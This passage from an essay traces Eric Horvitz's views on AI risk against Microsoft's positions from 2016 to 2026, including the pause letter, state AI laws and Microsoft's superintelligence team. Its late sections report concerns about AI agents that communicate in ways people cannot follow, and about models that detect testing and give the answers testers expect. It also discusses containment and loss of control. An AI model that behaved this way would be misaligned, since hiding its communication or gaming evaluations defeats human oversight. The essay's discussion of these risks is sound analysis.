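From 2016, Horvitz's work on AI's effects moved closer to the industry. According to his biography on Harvard Medical School's website, he co-founded the Partnership on AI and chaired its board. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings Microsoft and rivals such as Google, Amazon and Facebook together with universities and civil society groups. Its projects have covered subjects such as facial recognition, risk scores in criminal justice and the safety of AI systems.

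Horvitz also founded and chairs Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI and ethics in engineering and research. Its working groups have covered reliability and safety, bias, explanation, and collaboration between people and AI. He has said the committee's advice influenced Microsoft's commercial decisions.

The connection with the 2009 panel is looser here than with AI100 and rests mainly on Horvitz. But the subjects overlap considerably. The panel's second subgroup had wanted systems that explain their reasoning and work smoothly with people, and Microsoft later had groups of employees working on both. If there was influence between the panel and the company, some of it may have gone from the panel to Microsoft through Horvitz, who belonged to both.

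As head of Aether, Horvitz was almost by definition speaking for his employer. The Partnership is harder to classify, because companies founded it but outsiders sat on its board. The Intercept dates the start of a corporate lobbying effort around ethical AI to the same year, 2016. Committees like these can improve products and also make laws seem less necessary, and the people who run them may sincerely care only about improving the products.

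### Extinction and the proposed pause

In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to PulseAugur's *Microsoft CSO*, Horvitz thought a six-month pause wouldn't adequately address the risks, and preferred safety measures and responsible deployment. PulseAugur publishes machine-written summaries, so this is weak evidence for his exact words, but the position is consistent with the 2014 memo. The position also suited Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and was adding OpenAI's models to its products.

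In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Horvitz and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, both appear to have signed it, though the center's own list is the place to confirm this. If so, Horvitz had gone further than in 2009, when the interim report described scientists as comfortable. He would not have gone against Microsoft, since another of its senior executives signed too. Five months later Ng, his former colleague on the panel, accused large companies of spreading this fear to avoid competition.

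Signing the statement and rejecting a pause are consistent, because someone can think that a risk deserves more effort and also think that stopping for six months is a poor way to reduce it. But this combination was convenient for a company like Microsoft, since the statement didn't require it to do anything in particular and the pause would have cost it money.

### State laws in 2025

Horvitz differs most clearly from his employer on regulation. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. iAfrica reported that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban alongside Google, Meta and Amazon. Horvitz warned against slogans such as "no regulation" and said that rules, done properly, "can speed us up". He also worried that governments would have fewer chances to test and refine ways of dealing with AI's risks.

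The argument for letting states experiment is a good one. If fifty states can pass different laws, some will work badly, but other states can see which ones work. A company that has to obey all fifty will naturally notice the costs more than the lessons. Horvitz sided with the legislators on a question with money at stake.

His disagreement with Microsoft was mild in form. As reported, he attacked a slogan, not the company, and he defended regulation as a way of speeding AI up. iAfrica itself called the contradiction "apparent", and the lobbying was a matter of press reports. It is still useful evidence, because on this occasion Microsoft had a known interest in a particular law and Horvitz publicly leaned the other way. In 2009 there was no such law, so nobody could have run the same test. (The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July 2025.)

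### What Horvitz said in 2025 and 2026

Horvitz has recently expressed very high expectations of AI and a steady optimism about people. In October 2025 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that in fifty years people would see today's transformers as "a Franklin stove", according to The Tech's *we’ll see our current transformers as a Franklin stove* (2025). A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models, and the Franklin stove was an eighteenth-century improvement on the open fireplace. He presumably meant that the present technology is an early, crude version of what is coming. He thought AI could help people live healthier lives if they made the right choices.

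The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) describes a talk on 24 February 2026 in which Horvitz expected AI to change the "trajectory of human existence". But he compared it to steam and electricity, which took society decades to absorb, and expected fast change to be still under way in twenty years. He also predicted breakthroughs against Alzheimer's disease within the current generation's lifetime. This is the gradual change envisaged in 2009, with much larger effects, rather than an intelligence explosion, which would not leave society decades to reorganise itself.

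When a former student asked about safety, Horvitz said that companies producing AI models would at some point "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily took him to mean that these companies can't guarantee the safety of everything people do with their models. The comparison is reasonable for many uses, since a power company isn't responsible for what people plug in. It is less helpful for loss of control, where the danger would come from the model's own actions. It also benefits companies that supply models to others by shifting some of the responsibility to customers, although power companies are among the more heavily regulated businesses.

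Seventeen years after AAAI's interim report, one listener welcomed Horvitz's talk as a change from the "alarmist nature" of discussion in Silicon Valley.

He sounded more worried a few months later, in an editorial for the journal *Science* with Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss technical university. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes them as writing that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems "through recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". Performance may improve while people know less and less about how it was achieved. Horvitz and West also discussed AI agents that communicate in ways people can't follow, and models that recognise when someone is testing them and give the answers the tester expects.

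Horvitz, who convened the panel, has now described AI improving AI as already happening. He and West didn't predict a runaway process, at least in the passages that TechRadar quotes, and improvement cycles that still involve people can remain slow. But his account no longer includes the panel's old reason for scepticism, that no project could lead to such systems.

Horvitz's worry about understanding predates the change, since he gave New Scientist a similar warning about opaque systems in 2009. He seems always to have feared losing insight more than he feared a hostile machine. In the editorial, he and West also raised the possibility that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". People would then lose control without any machine taking it from them, which is close to the slow and insidious route in his 2014 memo.

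Their remedies are research and better design. They want explanations people can check from systems that contribute to their own development, agents that communicate in understandable ways, and tests that resemble real use. None of this conflicts with Microsoft's business. Horvitz has kept to narrower subjects when writing under the company's name. Microsoft's policy blog lists only three posts by him, on disinformation in 2021, a national research programme in 2024 and biosecurity in June 2026, and none has "superintelligence" in its title.

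Horvitz still links to the panel's interim report, the AI100 memo and his 2015 article with Dietterich on *Resources for the General Reader*, a page on his website. In a 2024 essay, he described commissioning the panel as part of a scientist's duty to the public. He also served on AAAI's 2025 panel, which gave loss of control far more space than the earlier panel had. He has made no known statement reconsidering the 2009 judgment of "low likelihood", and he may see nothing to retract, since he went on to recommend studying the danger anyway.

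### Microsoft's own superintelligence team

Microsoft has changed its position much more than Horvitz has. The company had no public view on superintelligence in 2009, and by late 2025 it was trying to build it. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had restricted it from pursuing such systems independently until the two companies revised the agreement in October 2025. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi now leads a Superintelligence team developing Microsoft's own advanced models, with self-sufficiency as the long-term aim.

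Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, calls the goal "humanist superintelligence". According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he means systems that solve problems in particular fields such as medicine, not ones that exceed people at everything. This doesn't meet the usual definition of superintelligence, which is closer to what Suleyman calls "the anti-goal", a system that improves itself, sets its own objectives and acts outside human control.

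In January 2026 he also argued that the industry was wrong to discuss alignment (getting AI systems to act in people's interests) before it had worked out containment (being able to set limits on them and enforce those limits). Without containment, he wrote, alignment amounts to asking nicely. A Microsoft executive was now treating loss of control as the first problem to solve, whereas the panel, led by a Microsoft scientist, had advised telling the public not to worry about it.

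His restraint is harder to see in the company's plans. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* covers a speech in June 2026 in which Suleyman announced seven new models. He said the computing power used to train leading models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, which means it doubled about every four and a half months. He expected another thousandfold increase within a few years and said intelligence was "now a function of compute". If so, it isn't obvious how Microsoft can keep adding computing power while confining the extra ability to chosen fields.

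Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said similar things about control. In September he also wanted any pursuit of superintelligence to "help humanity" (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). In an interview published on 21 October, he said that scaling up models had worked far better than he imagined in 2018, but that "alignment seems elusive" (Quasim, 2026, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*). He compared AI systems to employees who have access to sensitive information and might misuse it, and wanted monitoring and controls outside the model.

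Microsoft sells such controls. Quasim mentions Agent 365, a product that helps organisations manage their AI agents. Customers who worry about what agents might do are more likely to buy it, so Microsoft now has a commercial reason to talk about control, unlike in 2009. Nadella's concern may also be sincere, since Microsoft's business would suffer if its agents misbehaved.

In 2026 Horvitz's views are closer to his employer's than they were over state laws. He asks for insight into how AI systems work, Nadella asks for controls around them, and neither has called for Microsoft to stop building more capable models. But Horvitz recommended research on loss of control in 2014 and 2015, a decade before Microsoft had a superintelligence team or a product like Agent 365 to sell, so he can't have been following the company's present position on that subject.
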